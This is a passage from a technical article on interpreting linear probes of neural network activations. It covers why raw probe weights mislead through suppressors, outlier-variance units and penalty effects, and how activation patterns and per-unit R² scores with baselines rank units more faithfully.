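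In Llama the weight is more spread out, with the 100 heaviest components holding 34.8% of it. Components that are useless one at a time could still matter in combination, so the researchers used DAS to search all combinations of these 100. It found no direction that changed the prediction. They also checked whether the components' covariances with birth year were larger than chance would produce, and 3,976 of the 4,096 lay within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 suggest some real signal among much noise, since only about 11 purely random covariances would fall outside that range.

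### What held-out data can and cannot reveal

On Llama, the OLS probe's error rises from 0.05 on the fitting prompts to 0.38 on new prompts, which is enough to reveal the problem. Sampling noise can explain a rise of this size. For OLS with normally distributed predictors, the held-out error should be about (n/(n − d))² times the fitting error, where n is the number of fitting prompts and d is the number of units. With 6,400 prompts and 4,096 units, the factor is 7.7, which predicts a held-out error of 0.39.

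On the same test in the toy network, the OLS probe had a lower held-out error than the ridge probe (0.00043 compared with 0.0049), but it still had virtually no effect on the output. This test penalises only covariance that fails to recur in new samples. A quiet direction can covary reliably with the target even if the network doesn't use it, and OLS will still give it a large weight.

The study has several limits, most of which Emneby and colleagues state. It covers one language model and only continuous targets, whereas most probes are classifiers. On Llama, even the best ridge direction left more than half of the intervention loss. The researchers chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, without a separate test set. This gives ridge some advantage over OLS, though they had only about a dozen candidates. The theory shows that OLS is prone to picking up quiet, spurious directions,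 but it does not guarantee that ridge finds the directions the network uses.

Ridge also does not simply pick the directions with the most variance. The largest component in Llama has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the best ridge direction, but the ridge direction puts little weight on it.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The ratio λ/n acts as a soft threshold on variance. A component whose variance equals λ/n loses half its OLS weight, and components with lower variance lose more. The Llama experiment used λ = 10,000 and 8,000 prompts, which put the threshold at 1.25, so every component with a standard deviation below about 1.1 lost more than half its weight.

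Fitting error cannot be used to choose the penalty, because it rises steadily with λ and so is always lowest for OLS. Choosing by held-out error would have ruled out OLS on Llama but not in the toy network. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that gives the best interventions. This works well for birth years, where we know what the model should predict after the swap, but it is much harder for a property with no obvious effect on the output. The penalty can also be too strong, as on Llama, where the intervention loss rose again at large λ as the weights approached the covariances with the target (a form of activation pattern).

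A penalty also reduces accuracy when the signal has low variance. Suppose the component with standard deviation 0.001 matched the target perfectly except in scale. OLS would give it a weight of 1,000 and predict the target exactly. Ridge with λ = 80 would cut the weight to 0.1 and the R² to almost zero. The penalty shrinks components according to their variance alone, so it shrinks low-variance signal as much as low-variance noise.

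A linear read-out can need large weights to recover a real signal. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that counts the spaces in an input of up to L characters. Softmax attention averages over the input, which leaves only small gaps between the counts, and a linear read-out has to scale those gaps back up to one. In a version that normalises after attention, the weight norm this requires grows as L to the power 1.5. When they trained the model to count to 1,000, all 1,001 counts (including zero) ended up on an arc of 0.0002 radians. When a classifier replaced the regression, the norms of its weight vectors stayed below 7, but the gap between the winning score and the next shrank to about a millionth. These read-outs were part of the trained model, not probes fitted afterwards, but the geometry is the same. A large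 norm may therefore be what the task needs, and its size alone does not show whether it comes from signal or noise.

### Classifiers on separable data

The problem can be worse for logistic probes, because without a penalty there may be no best weights. The logistic loss on one input is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the probe's score, counted as positive if it favours the correct class. The loss is 0.31 at m = 1, 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.00005 at m = 10, and it never reaches zero. If some set of weights classifies every training input correctly, doubling the weights and the constant term doubles every m and lowers the loss again. The weights can therefore grow without limit, and their final size depends on when the software stops.

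The ranking of the weights can change as they grow, unless they all grow in proportion. When one direction separates the classes with some margin, many nearby directions also separate them, and the ranking depends on which of these the software is moving towards.

Separable data are common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 168 combinations of layer and dataset, and a linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of them. Some fits did not fully converge, so the researchers treat the count as a rough diagnostic. RAPTOR, short for Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe, adds a squared penalty, tries 100 strengths for each layer and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy.

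Gao and colleagues compared a tuned penalty with a fixed penalty of 1/n on the average loss. The fixed penalty is the same strength as the setting C = 1 in common software, which *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* also used. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, averaged over layers, models and datasets. It also made the probe's direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the data and refitted, the directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with the fixed penalty. The usual default penalty can therefore be too weak.

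The difference between the two class means gave a more stable direction than RAPTOR on average, but was 7.2 points less accurate.

### Equally accurate probes with different weights

Probes of similar accuracy can differ far more than this in direction. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes for toxic text on different sets of 500 examples, and the average cosine between their weight vectors was 0.25.

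In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found even less agreement in a small model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating its internal state. They trained each probe with five random seeds, which also changed the data split. The table shows some of the maze probes, all trained on the same 512-dimensional state. Two random directions in that space typically have an absolute cosine of 0.035.

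| What the probe predicts about a cell | Accuracy | Mean cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| It is a wall | 100% | 0.79 |
| It is on the best path | 98.6% | 0.77 |
| It is a corner | 81.0% | 0.19 |
| It is near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 |
| It is a dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

The dead-end probes were more than 80% accurate, but their directions agreed no better than random ones. In the model's second internal state, the corner probes' directions agreed well, with a cosine of 0.81, so the instability depends on the representation as well as the property. In Sudoku, directions for the same property had a cosine of about 0.71.

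A ranking of units by weight norm can come out the same with every seed and still be untrustworthy. The noise formula gives a large weight to any unit that the others predict almost perfectly, and which units these are depends only on the activations. The near-copies in the three-unit example might get weights of 7.9 and −7.9 in one sample and −7.9 and 7.9 in the next. The two directions would be nearly opposite, but both samples would rank the same two uninformative units at the top. Comparing the signed weights across samples, rather than their norms, would reveal the problem.

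### Units with very large variance

Because raw weights also depend on each unit's scale, a unit that varies a lot can look unimportant. Transformers contain some extreme cases.

*BERT Busters* (2021) found a few "outlier dimensions" in the layer outputs of six BERT-type models and four other transformers. In the BERT models, disabling them changed fewer than 0.0001% of the parameters but badly disrupted performance. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, define an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance. The highest variance they found in GPT-2 was about 3,512, compared with 4.9 in BERT.

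Newer models have extreme units too. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models for "massive activations", defined as values above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token, and found them in 20. The largest value was 696,320, in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, where the median was 31. The maximum varied widely between model families and stayed below 1,000 in some recent Qwen models.

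However, a unit can have large activations but little variance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations sit at a single token position and hardly change from one input to another. Centering removes a constant of any size, so such a unit may contribute nothing to a probe. Measured variance is generally less concentrated in single units than these large values might suggest. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the most variable unit accounted for 9% of the total variance on average, and for between 1% and 17% in individual models. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two principal components can explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

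High-variance units can carry a lot of information, but one can't assume that they always do. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on classification tasks and then tried to do each task with a threshold on the single most variable unit. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a given question, GPT-2 reached 87.8% accuracy with all its units and 85.9% with just that one. BERT reached 90.1% and 69.7%, although its fifth-largest outlier unit did almost as well as the full model.

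If two uncorrelated units each have a correlation of 0.5 with a target of variance 1, each explains a quarter of the target's variance. But if one unit has variance 1 and the other has variance 3,512, like the outlier in GPT-2, their OLS probe weights are 0.5 and 0.0084. The raw weights make the outlier look 59 times less important than the other unit, although both are equally informative.

### What standardising repairs

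The usual remedy is to standardise each unit, dividing its activations by their standard deviation before fitting. In the example, both weights then become 0.5. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that standardising does not affect whether a linear probe can separate the classes, and that most earlier work still trained probes on raw activations.

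With a penalty, standardising also changes what the probe learns. If λ/n = 1, ridge on the raw activations halves the ordinary unit's weight to 0.25 but leaves the outlier's at 0.0084. The outlier's weight is then 30 times smaller than the ordinary unit's, but the outlier contributes twice as much to the prediction. After standardising, the penalty affects both units equally. Gao and colleagues standardise so that a few units with high variance do not dominate the choice of penalty.

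They then divide the weights by the standard deviations again to get a direction they can add to the model's raw activations. This is right for steering, but it brings back the scale problem, so a ranking of units should use the weights from before this step.

Standardising does not correct for correlation between units. The near-copies in the three-unit example already had a standard deviation of 1 and still got weights of 7.9. Standardising can also magnify noise in a unit that is almost constant. Whitening goes further and rescales every principal component to variance 1, which magnifies the noise in all the low-variance ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated representation built from three variables and a little noise. The three variables explained more than 95% of the variance of the first three whitened components, but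 less than 30% of the variance of the first 64, most of which were noise scaled up to the same size as the signal.

### Suppressors survive the penalty

Ridge does not remove suppressor units, because it mainly shrinks weights along low-variance directions, and suppression can occur without one. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the smaller of the two principal component variances is 0.47. With 8,000 inputs, the penalty of λ = 80 that cut a noise weight from 11 to 0.001 sets the threshold at only 0.01, so the units keep weights of 0.98 and −0.98. More data does not remove the suppressor either, because its OLS weight of −1 is the correct value for the whole population.

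## Turning probe weights into activation patterns

Probe weights specify how to combine the units into an output. Ranking the units requires knowing how much each one changes when the output changes, which a single matrix formula gives for any fitted linear probe. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues derived this formula for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013; journal version 2014). They warned that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut the wrong tissue.

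### Backward and forward models

Haufe and colleagues call a probe a backward model, because it runs from the measurements back to the signal behind them. For an input with activations x, the probe computes z = Wᵀx. A forward model runs in the other direction:

x = Az + ε.

Each column of the d-by-k matrix A is the activation pattern of one output. The jth entry in that column is the change in unit j associated with an increase of one in that output. The term ε is the part of the activations that the outputs do not explain.

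This equation alone does not determine A, since ε could make up for any error in it. Haufe and colleagues therefore require ε to be uncorrelated with z, so that everything that varies linearly with the outputs goes into Az. Multiplying both sides by zᵀ and averaging over the inputs then removes ε and leaves Cov(X, Z) = A Cov(Z). Because Z = XW, the left side equals Cov(X) W, and so

A = Cov(X) W Cov(Z)⁻¹.

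The inverse exists as long as no output is a weighted sum of the others.

In the running example, units 1 and 3 both equal s + d, and unit 2 equals the nuisance d. The covariance matrix has rows (5, 4, 5), (4, 4, 4) and (5, 4, 5). The weights (1, −1, 0) recover s exactly, so the output has variance 1 and the last factor changes nothing.

| Unit | Weight | Row of Cov(X) times the weights | Pattern |
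|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 − 4 + 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 − 4 + 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 − 4 + 0 | 1 |

In the pattern, the suppressor's value is zero and the two copies have equal values, even though the probe gave one of them zero weight. The solution (10, −1, −9) gives the same pattern, since 50 − 4 − 45 = 1 and 40 − 4 − 36 = 0. All weights that compute the same output have the same pattern.

Without unit 3, this example is the same as Haufe and colleagues' first one, where the nuisance is a heartbeat. In their second example, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. The formula turns those weights, (1, 2), into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

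Converting probe weights into activation patterns requires the covariance of the units. In the running example, reversing the probe with the pseudo-inverse of W instead gives (0.5, −0.5, 0), which still includes the suppressor.

### The pattern as a regression

The same numbers come out of an ordinary regression. Let xⱼ be the column of X that holds unit j's activations, and predict it from the k outputs by OLS. The coefficients aⱼ minimise ‖xⱼ − Zaⱼ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives ZᵀZaⱼ = Zᵀxⱼ, so

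aⱼ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀxⱼ.

Stacking these solutions as rows, one per unit, gives XᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. Replacing the first Z with XW gives XᵀXW(ZᵀZ)⁻¹, which equals Cov(X) W Cov(Z)⁻¹ because the factors of n cancel. Row j of A therefore holds the coefficients of an encoding model that predicts unit j from the subspace activity.

Haufe and colleagues credit this route to earlier work by Parra and colleagues. A researcher who expects only a few units to respond can add an L1 penalty to the regression to make the pattern itself sparse, which sparse probe weights do not guarantee. The regression also works when the outputs come from a nonlinear model. For instance, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* used kernel ridge regression, which need not have one weight per feature, and computed the covariance of every brain connection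 with the predicted score.

Each of these regressions involves only one unit and the outputs. If the layer gained a near-copy of unit j and the outputs stayed the same, aⱼ would not change, but refitting the probe could change unit j's weight completely.

Like probe weights, patterns change if someone re-mixes the probe's outputs by replacing Z with ZR. In the version of the running example with outputs s and d, the rows of A for units 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with lengths 1.41, 1 and 1.41. With outputs s + d and d, the rows become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), all of length 1. The regression still predicts the same activity, Zaⱼ, for each unit, because the new coefficients exactly undo the mixing. With several outputs, the predictions are therefore a safer basis for comparing units than the lengths of the pattern rows.

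### An OLS probe adds nothing to plain covariances

The OLS weights are Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, F). Putting them into the formula for A gives

A = Cov(X) Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, F) Cov(Z)⁻¹ = Cov(X, F) Cov(Z)⁻¹.

The inverse covariance of the units, which produced both the suppressors and the outlier norms, has cancelled. With a single label, Cov(Z) is a number, so the pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with the label, which can be computed without fitting a probe. If that label has two classes, the covariance is proportional to the difference between the unit's class means. With several labels, the last factor still combines the covariances between one unit and the different labels, but it never combines covariances from different units.

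In the earlier example, the near-copies had OLS weights about 700 times that of the equally useless third unit, but their covariances with the target are typically about 0.011 in size, the same as the third unit's.

In *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models*, Treder, Shock and colleagues (2021) predicted people's ages from brain scans and mapped the activation pattern of an OLS model fitted on the whole training set. Their method also rescales the model's coefficients, but by one common factor. The shortcut would therefore have worked here. They did not need the regression for the map, because the covariance of each brain component with age would have produced the same map up to scale.

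The cancellation is exact only for OLS and linear discriminant analysis, not for penalised probes, and only if both covariances are computed from the data used for fitting.

### Patterns of penalised probes

The ridge weights are (Cov(X) + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ Cov(X, F), where I is the identity matrix. When λ/n is much larger than the variance of every principal component, the sum in brackets is almost (λ/n)I, so the weights are almost (n/λ) Cov(X, F). As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches that of Cov(X, F), the covariance of the units with the label, which is the OLS pattern.

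The ridge probe's pattern approaches a different vector. Haufe and colleagues show that, in the two-class case, this vector is the difference between the class means multiplied once more by Cov(X), which they describe as smoothing. In the running example, this multiplication makes the suppressor reappear in the pattern.

| Ridge strength, λ/n | Output is proportional to | Weight of unit 2 relative to unit 1 | Pattern of unit 2 relative to unit 1 |
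|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | s | −2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | s + 0.002d | −1.995 | 0.01 |
| 1 | s + 0.2d | −1.6 | 0.44 |
| 4 | s + 0.5d | −1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | s + 0.96d | −0.08 | 0.79 |

A penalised probe does not completely cancel the nuisance d, so its output contains some of d, and unit 2 varies with that output. This effect is negligible with a light penalty, but at a penalty strength of 100 the weights are a better guide to the signal than the pattern is.

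Haufe and colleagues give a more general version of this warning. Any noise left in a probe's output makes noise-related units show up in the pattern, so they advise checking held-out accuracy before interpreting a pattern. When labels are available, a simpler precaution is to use each unit's covariance with the labels instead of with the probe's output.

### Comparisons of weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 artificial datasets with 64 channels, using the same layout of signal and distractor as the later benchmark by Wilming and colleagues. The signal made up 10% of the mixture, the distractor 60% and the noise 30%. They correlated each method's result with the true pattern of the signal.

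| Method | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns, all versions | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties helped, but even the best weights did worse than a plain covariance. The patterns did not do significantly better than the covariance, even though the cancellation is only approximate for logistic regressions like these probes.

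In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for concept activation vectors in trained networks. These vectors are directions that represent a human concept in a network's activations, and researchers usually take them from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues planted known concepts, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, in three image datasets and used pairs of images with and without each concept to establish its true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the vision network VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of an SVM were, although the weights separated the two sets of images better. The neurons with the largest entries in the timestamp pattern responded to the timestamp, but some of those with the largest SVM weights responded to other things. The test favors the pattern,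 because the pattern is itself a difference between average activations with and without the concept.

In Mehrafarin and Konstas's chain-of-thought probes of language models, the patterns varied less than the weights when the training questions changed. The difference between the class means was as stable as the pattern, with a median cosine of 0.99 between its two least similar versions, and was nearly identical to the pattern. Converting the weights therefore gained almost nothing over subtracting the two class means, even though these probes had an L2 penalty.

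Two details of the method probably raise this figure. Any two versions of a probe shared three quarters of their training questions. The comparison also used the units' original scales, on which a few highly variable units can dominate the cosine between two patterns.

### Subspaces without labels

Using the probe to find activation patterns is still worthwhile when there is no label to correlate with the units. The structural probe is the clearest case, because a tree distance belongs to a pair of words and so gives no single number per word to compare with a unit's activation. But the probe gives every word k coordinates, and one can regress each unit on those. The same applies to a direction found by Distributed Alignment Search, which comes from the outcomes of interventions and need not predict any label well.

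A probe also extends an analysis to unlabelled inputs. Parse trees take a lot of work to produce by hand, but a probe fitted to a few thousand parsed sentences can compute Z for any amount of text. The researcher can then estimate the pattern from far more text than was labelled. However, the pattern describes the probe's output on the new text, including any errors.

### Fitting encoder and decoder weights together

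Some methods keep the two sets of weights separate from the start. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes such a method for recordings in which single neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once. Ordinary principal component analysis compresses the activity with a matrix D and reconstructs it with the transpose of D. The demixed version allows a different matrix, F, for the reconstruction.

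In this method X has one row per neuron. The first step is to split X into averages, such as a part that depends on the stimulus and a part that depends on the animal's decision. For the stimulus part X_s, the method then chooses D and F to minimise

‖X_s − FDX‖².

The decoder D extracts the components, and the encoder F specifies how strongly each neuron expresses them. If D is fixed and we ignore the penalty that Kobak and colleagues add against overfitting, OLS regression of X_s on the components gives the best F. This F is an activation pattern, with averaged activity in place of the raw recordings.

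Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four datasets from monkeys and rats, with 214 to 956 neurons each. They found that each component was spread over the whole population. Its encoder weights formed a single peak around zero, with no separate group of neurons that mainly expressed it. They also searched for clusters of neurons using the weights on 15 components at once, and found only one cluster in each dataset.

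If the units of a language model behave the same way, they vary continuously, and a list of "syntax units" has no natural cut-off. These results come from the frontal cortex of animals, so they may not hold for artificial networks. A distribution with one peak can also have a few extreme units in its tails, which a search for clusters would not identify as a group.

### Causes, correlated nuisances and scale

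A pattern shows which units vary with the output, but not which ones the network uses. In the earlier example, unit A equals the property plus noise, and unit B equals A plus further noise. The best probe is A/2, with weights 0.5 and 0. The pattern gives both units an entry of 2, which correctly shows that B varies with the output as much as A does. The entries would be the same whether the next layer took its input from A, B or neither.

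Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments suggest that even a very stable difference may be little use for steering. For each question, they built a direction from the average of the activations that had led to a correct answer and the average of those that had not. Turning Llama's state towards that direction before it answered raised its mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average of the directions for all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. This averaged direction is a contrast similar to the probe's pattern, except that it subtracts only half of the second average.

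A nuisance that correlates with the signal also enters the pattern. Suppose that s and d in the running example have a covariance of 0.5, as they might if the signal tended to be stronger late in a text. The probe x₁ − x₂ still recovers s exactly, but the pattern is now (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), with a nonzero entry for unit 2 even though that unit contains only d. Haufe and colleagues don't regard such an entry as an error, because unit 2 does depend statistically on s in these data. Weights are worse in this respect, since they can also be large for units with no such dependence.

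Finally, a pattern in raw units depends on each unit's scale, in the opposite way from the weights. In the earlier example of two equally informative units with variances of 1 and 3,512, the weights made the high-variance unit look 59 times less important, whereas the pattern, with entries of 1 and 59, makes it look 59 times more important. Pahde and colleagues describe the pattern as invariant under feature scaling. This is true in the sense that the pattern still points along the concept after rescaling, because rescaling changes the concept's direction too. However, rescaling can still change how the entries rank.

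Treder and colleagues mention a version that does not depend on each unit's scale, called structure coefficients, which are the correlations of each unit with the probe's output. Both units in the example get 0.71. Correlations scored lower in Haufe and colleagues' simulation because the distractor added variance to some of the channels that carried the signal, which reduced their correlation with the label. But Haufe and colleagues note that covariance can favour a channel with a huge artefact that is only slightly related to the task.

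Whether to use pattern entries or correlations depends on what one wants to know. A pattern entry measures how much a unit changes when the signal s rises by one, so a unit that equals s and a unit that equals s + d both have an entry of 1. Their correlations with s are 1 and 0.45. The squared correlation is the share of a unit's variance that the signal explains, which is all of it for the first unit and a fifth for the second.

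## Predicting each unit's response from the probe subspace

For a probe with k outputs, a unit's squared correlation with the output generalizes to the R² of a regression that predicts the unit from all k outputs. Ranking units by this R² avoids the main faults of the weight norm but has some faults of its own.

No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure below on a language model. The procedure combines steps that researchers have used separately, in neuroscience and in encoding models that start from labels.

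### The procedure

1. Fit the probe on one set of inputs and check how well it decodes held-out inputs. Use a penalty, since an OLS probe may consist largely of directions along which the activations hardly vary. Then replace W with an orthonormal basis of the same subspace.
2. Compute Z = XW on new inputs, which need no labels. (On the fitting inputs, the outputs of an OLS probe covary with each unit exactly as the labels do, chance included.) Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so keep all the tokens of a document in the same set.
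3. Regress each unit on the k columns of Z with ridge regression, one unit at a time, and choose the penalty by cross-validation. The penalty matters mainly when inputs are scarce relative to k. Shen and colleagues, whose encoding models start from labels, tried nine strengths between 0.001 and 100,000.
4. Compute each unit's R² on inputs that played no part in step 3. An OLS regression on k irrelevant predictors explains about k/n of a unit's variance in its own fitting data, which is 6.4% for 512 outputs and 8,000 inputs. Held-out data remove this gain.
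5. Repeat the first four steps with baseline subspaces that have nothing to do with the property. Every unit helps to make up Z, so even a meaningless subspace predicts it to some extent.
6. Report the distribution of R² over all units, along with each unit's variance. A list of the top 20 units always contains 20 units, whether or not any group stands apart from the rest. R² also ignores scale. If two units with variances of 1 and 3,512 both have an R² of 0.25, the explained variance is 0.25 in one and 878 in the other.

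### The score in the running example

In the running example, the probe recovers the signal s exactly, so Z = s.

| Unit | Activation | Weight | R² on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s + d | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | d | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | s + d | 0 | 0.2 |

The suppressor gets zero and the two copies tie, as they should.

The probe's own R² is 1, so the two directions of prediction can give very different results. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call a neural response sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from the response, and specific to the feature if the feature accounts for most of the response's variation. In these terms, the layer in the example is perfectly sensitive to s, but none of its units is very specific to s.

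For a single output, the score is the square of the structure coefficient. Nimon, Zientek and Thompson (2015), in *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, advise reading this coefficient together with the weights. A large weight with a small coefficient indicates suppression, as in unit 2. Redundancy shows up as a small weight with a large coefficient, as in unit 3. In their simulations of 675,000 samples of 20 to 200 cases, the squared coefficients were too low by 0.03 on average, and a standard correction reduced this bias to 0.01.

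With this score, the near-copies in the earlier example also no longer stand out. They had OLS weights of 7.9 and −7.9 although they were unrelated to the target. Those weights multiply the tiny difference between the two copies, and neither copy varies much with that difference. All three units in that example get the same R² on average, but that average is one third, which is high for units that carry no information about the target.

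### When the weight norm gives the right answer

Re-mixing the probe's outputs does not change an OLS regression's prediction of a unit, so it does not change the R² either. In the earlier probe for both s and d, re-mixing moved unit 2 from the largest weight norm to the smallest, but all three units have an R² of 1 in every version because s and d together determine them. Ridge regression's predictions and R² stay the same only if the re-mixing is a rotation or reflection, which is one reason step 1 uses an orthonormal basis.

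Written out for OLS, with Σ for the covariance matrix of the units, the score of unit j is

R²ⱼ = [ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹WᵀΣ]ⱼⱼ / Σⱼⱼ.

Suppose that the activations are white, meaning that the units are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Then Σ is the identity matrix. If the columns of W are also orthonormal, WᵀW is the identity matrix too, and the formula reduces to

R²ⱼ = [WWᵀ]ⱼⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖².

In this case each unit's squared weight norm equals its explained variance, so ranking units by norm is correct. With four white units and the probe columns (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), the units' R² values are 0.64, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.64.

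Real activations are far from white, and whitening them would replace the units with mixtures of units.

### How much prediction is automatic

The squared row norms of an orthonormal W sum to k, since each of its k columns has length one. If the activations are white, any k-dimensional subspace therefore explains an average of k/d of the variance per unit. For 512 dimensions in a layer of 4,096 units, that average is 12.5% whether the subspace comes from a good probe or is chosen at random, so only the differences between units can be informative. In a random subspace of this size, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and the best of the 4,096 units would reach about 15%.

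Correlated units make the automatic share much larger. The table compares white activations with a layer in which one principal component has half the total variance and the other 4,095 split the rest equally. Going by the results of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the second case is not extreme for a middle layer.

| Baseline subspace | 1 dimension | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, white activations | 0.02% | 12.5% |
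| Random directions, one dominant component | 17% | 56% |
| Directions drawn from the activations' covariance, one dominant component | 49% | 56% |
| OLS probe for shuffled labels, either layer | 0.02% | 12.5% |

The figures are average shares of the layer's total variance. A random direction usually captures enough of the dominant component to predict every unit that loads on it. A researcher who compares a probe with the white-noise figure of k/d could therefore mistake this effect for a property of the probe.

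Neuroscientists often use the baseline in the third row. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) compared the ten main dimensions of monkeys' neural activity during preparation for a reach with the ten main dimensions during the reach itself. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they drew random sets of dimensions according to the covariance of the recordings, so that directions with more variance came up more often. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* drew 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces in the same way. Neither study predicted single neurons' responses from the subspaces, but the same baseline can be used for that.

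Random directions of this kind are a good baseline for a probe that captures a lot of variance, but they are too strict for one that captures little, as many OLS probes do. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe with the same penalty gives a baseline suited to the probe. With random labels, every principal component contributes about equally to the output of an OLS probe, so the output explains 1/d of each unit's variance on average, no matter how correlated the units are. This is also why the three units in the near-copy example each scored one third.

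Under a very heavy ridge penalty, the weights are nearly proportional to the chance covariances, which have the same covariance structure as the activations. The shuffled probe is then effectively a draw from the third row of the table. The shuffled probe should use the penalty chosen for the real labels, because cross-validation on shuffled labels would tend to pick the heaviest one. For a structural probe, swapping parse trees between sentences of equal length shuffles the labels.

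A unit that scores well above this baseline varies with the probe subspace more than we would expect it to vary with an arbitrary one. A unit below the baseline may still carry the property. In the running example, an OLS probe for shuffled labels would explain half of each unit's variance on average, because the layer's activations vary in only two dimensions. The probe for s recovers the signal perfectly, yet it explains only 0.2, 0 and 0.2 of the units' variance, which is below the baseline for every unit. The example exaggerates the problem because it is so small; with one output and 4,096 units, the OLS baseline is only 0.02%.

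### Taking the unit out of its own predictor

A more direct way to avoid the circularity is to fit a new probe for each unit, leaving that unit out, and to predict the unit's response from the new probe's output. Leaving out a tenth of the units at a time is faster, because it takes ten probes instead of thousands.

However, this can make matters worse. If we leave out unit 1 of the running example, the probe uses its copy instead and still recovers s, so unit 1 scores 0.2 as before. The same holds for unit 3. If we leave out unit 2, the probe can no longer cancel the nuisance d, and its output is proportional to s + d. Since unit 2 equals d, this output explains 80% of its variance. Unit 2 therefore gets the highest score, 0.8, although it is the only unit without information about s.

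The method can also miss units that carry the property. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, where the two units are independent and have equal variance, so each accounts for half of the label's variance. A probe without unit 1 can use only x₂, which does not help predict x₁, so unit 1 scores zero. When units are left out this way, their scores reflect only the information they share with other units.

Predicting the units from the labels removes the circularity without these side effects. In the running example, s itself explains 0.2, 0 and 0.2 of the variance in the three units. This is the better choice when every input has a label. The probe subspace is needed mainly for the cases described earlier, such as tree distances and unlabelled text.

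### Probes that decode badly

The scores can rise even as the probe gets worse and, as the running example shows, a poor probe can still explain much of a unit's response. The last row uses the probe from which we left out unit 2.

| Probe | Output is proportional to | R² for decoding s | Units 1 and 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | s | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ridge, strength 1 | s + 0.2d | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
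| Ridge, strength 4 | s + 0.5d | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| OLS without unit 2 | s + d | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

The nuisance has more variance than the signal, so an output that contains some of the nuisance predicts the units better. This is a drawback of the penalty recommended in step 1, so it helps to repeat the analysis at several penalty strengths and check whether the ranking holds.

For an OLS probe with one output, the R² from predicting a unit's response from that output is exactly the unit's squared correlation with the label divided by the probe's R², when all three are computed on the fitting data. If a unit shares 2% of its variance with the label, the output explains 4% of the unit's variance when the probe's R² is 0.5, and 20% when it is 0.1. Unit R² values from two layers are therefore comparable only if the probes decode about equally well.

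How well a probe ought to decode depends on what is possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's R² between a floor, which is the R² that some simple part of the input already achieves, and a ceiling, which is the best R² that the whole input allows. The useful number is then

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. For one quantity, the largest model's probe scored 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data of a different kind, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about 80% of the available range in both cases. When R² is low, the probe may therefore be faithfully reading out an uncertain quantity. A score near the floor is more worrying for a list of units, because the subspace may then represent only the simple input. Garg also computed floors from the text alone for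 four influential studies of language models, and the text largely explained some of the results.

### Probes with too many outputs

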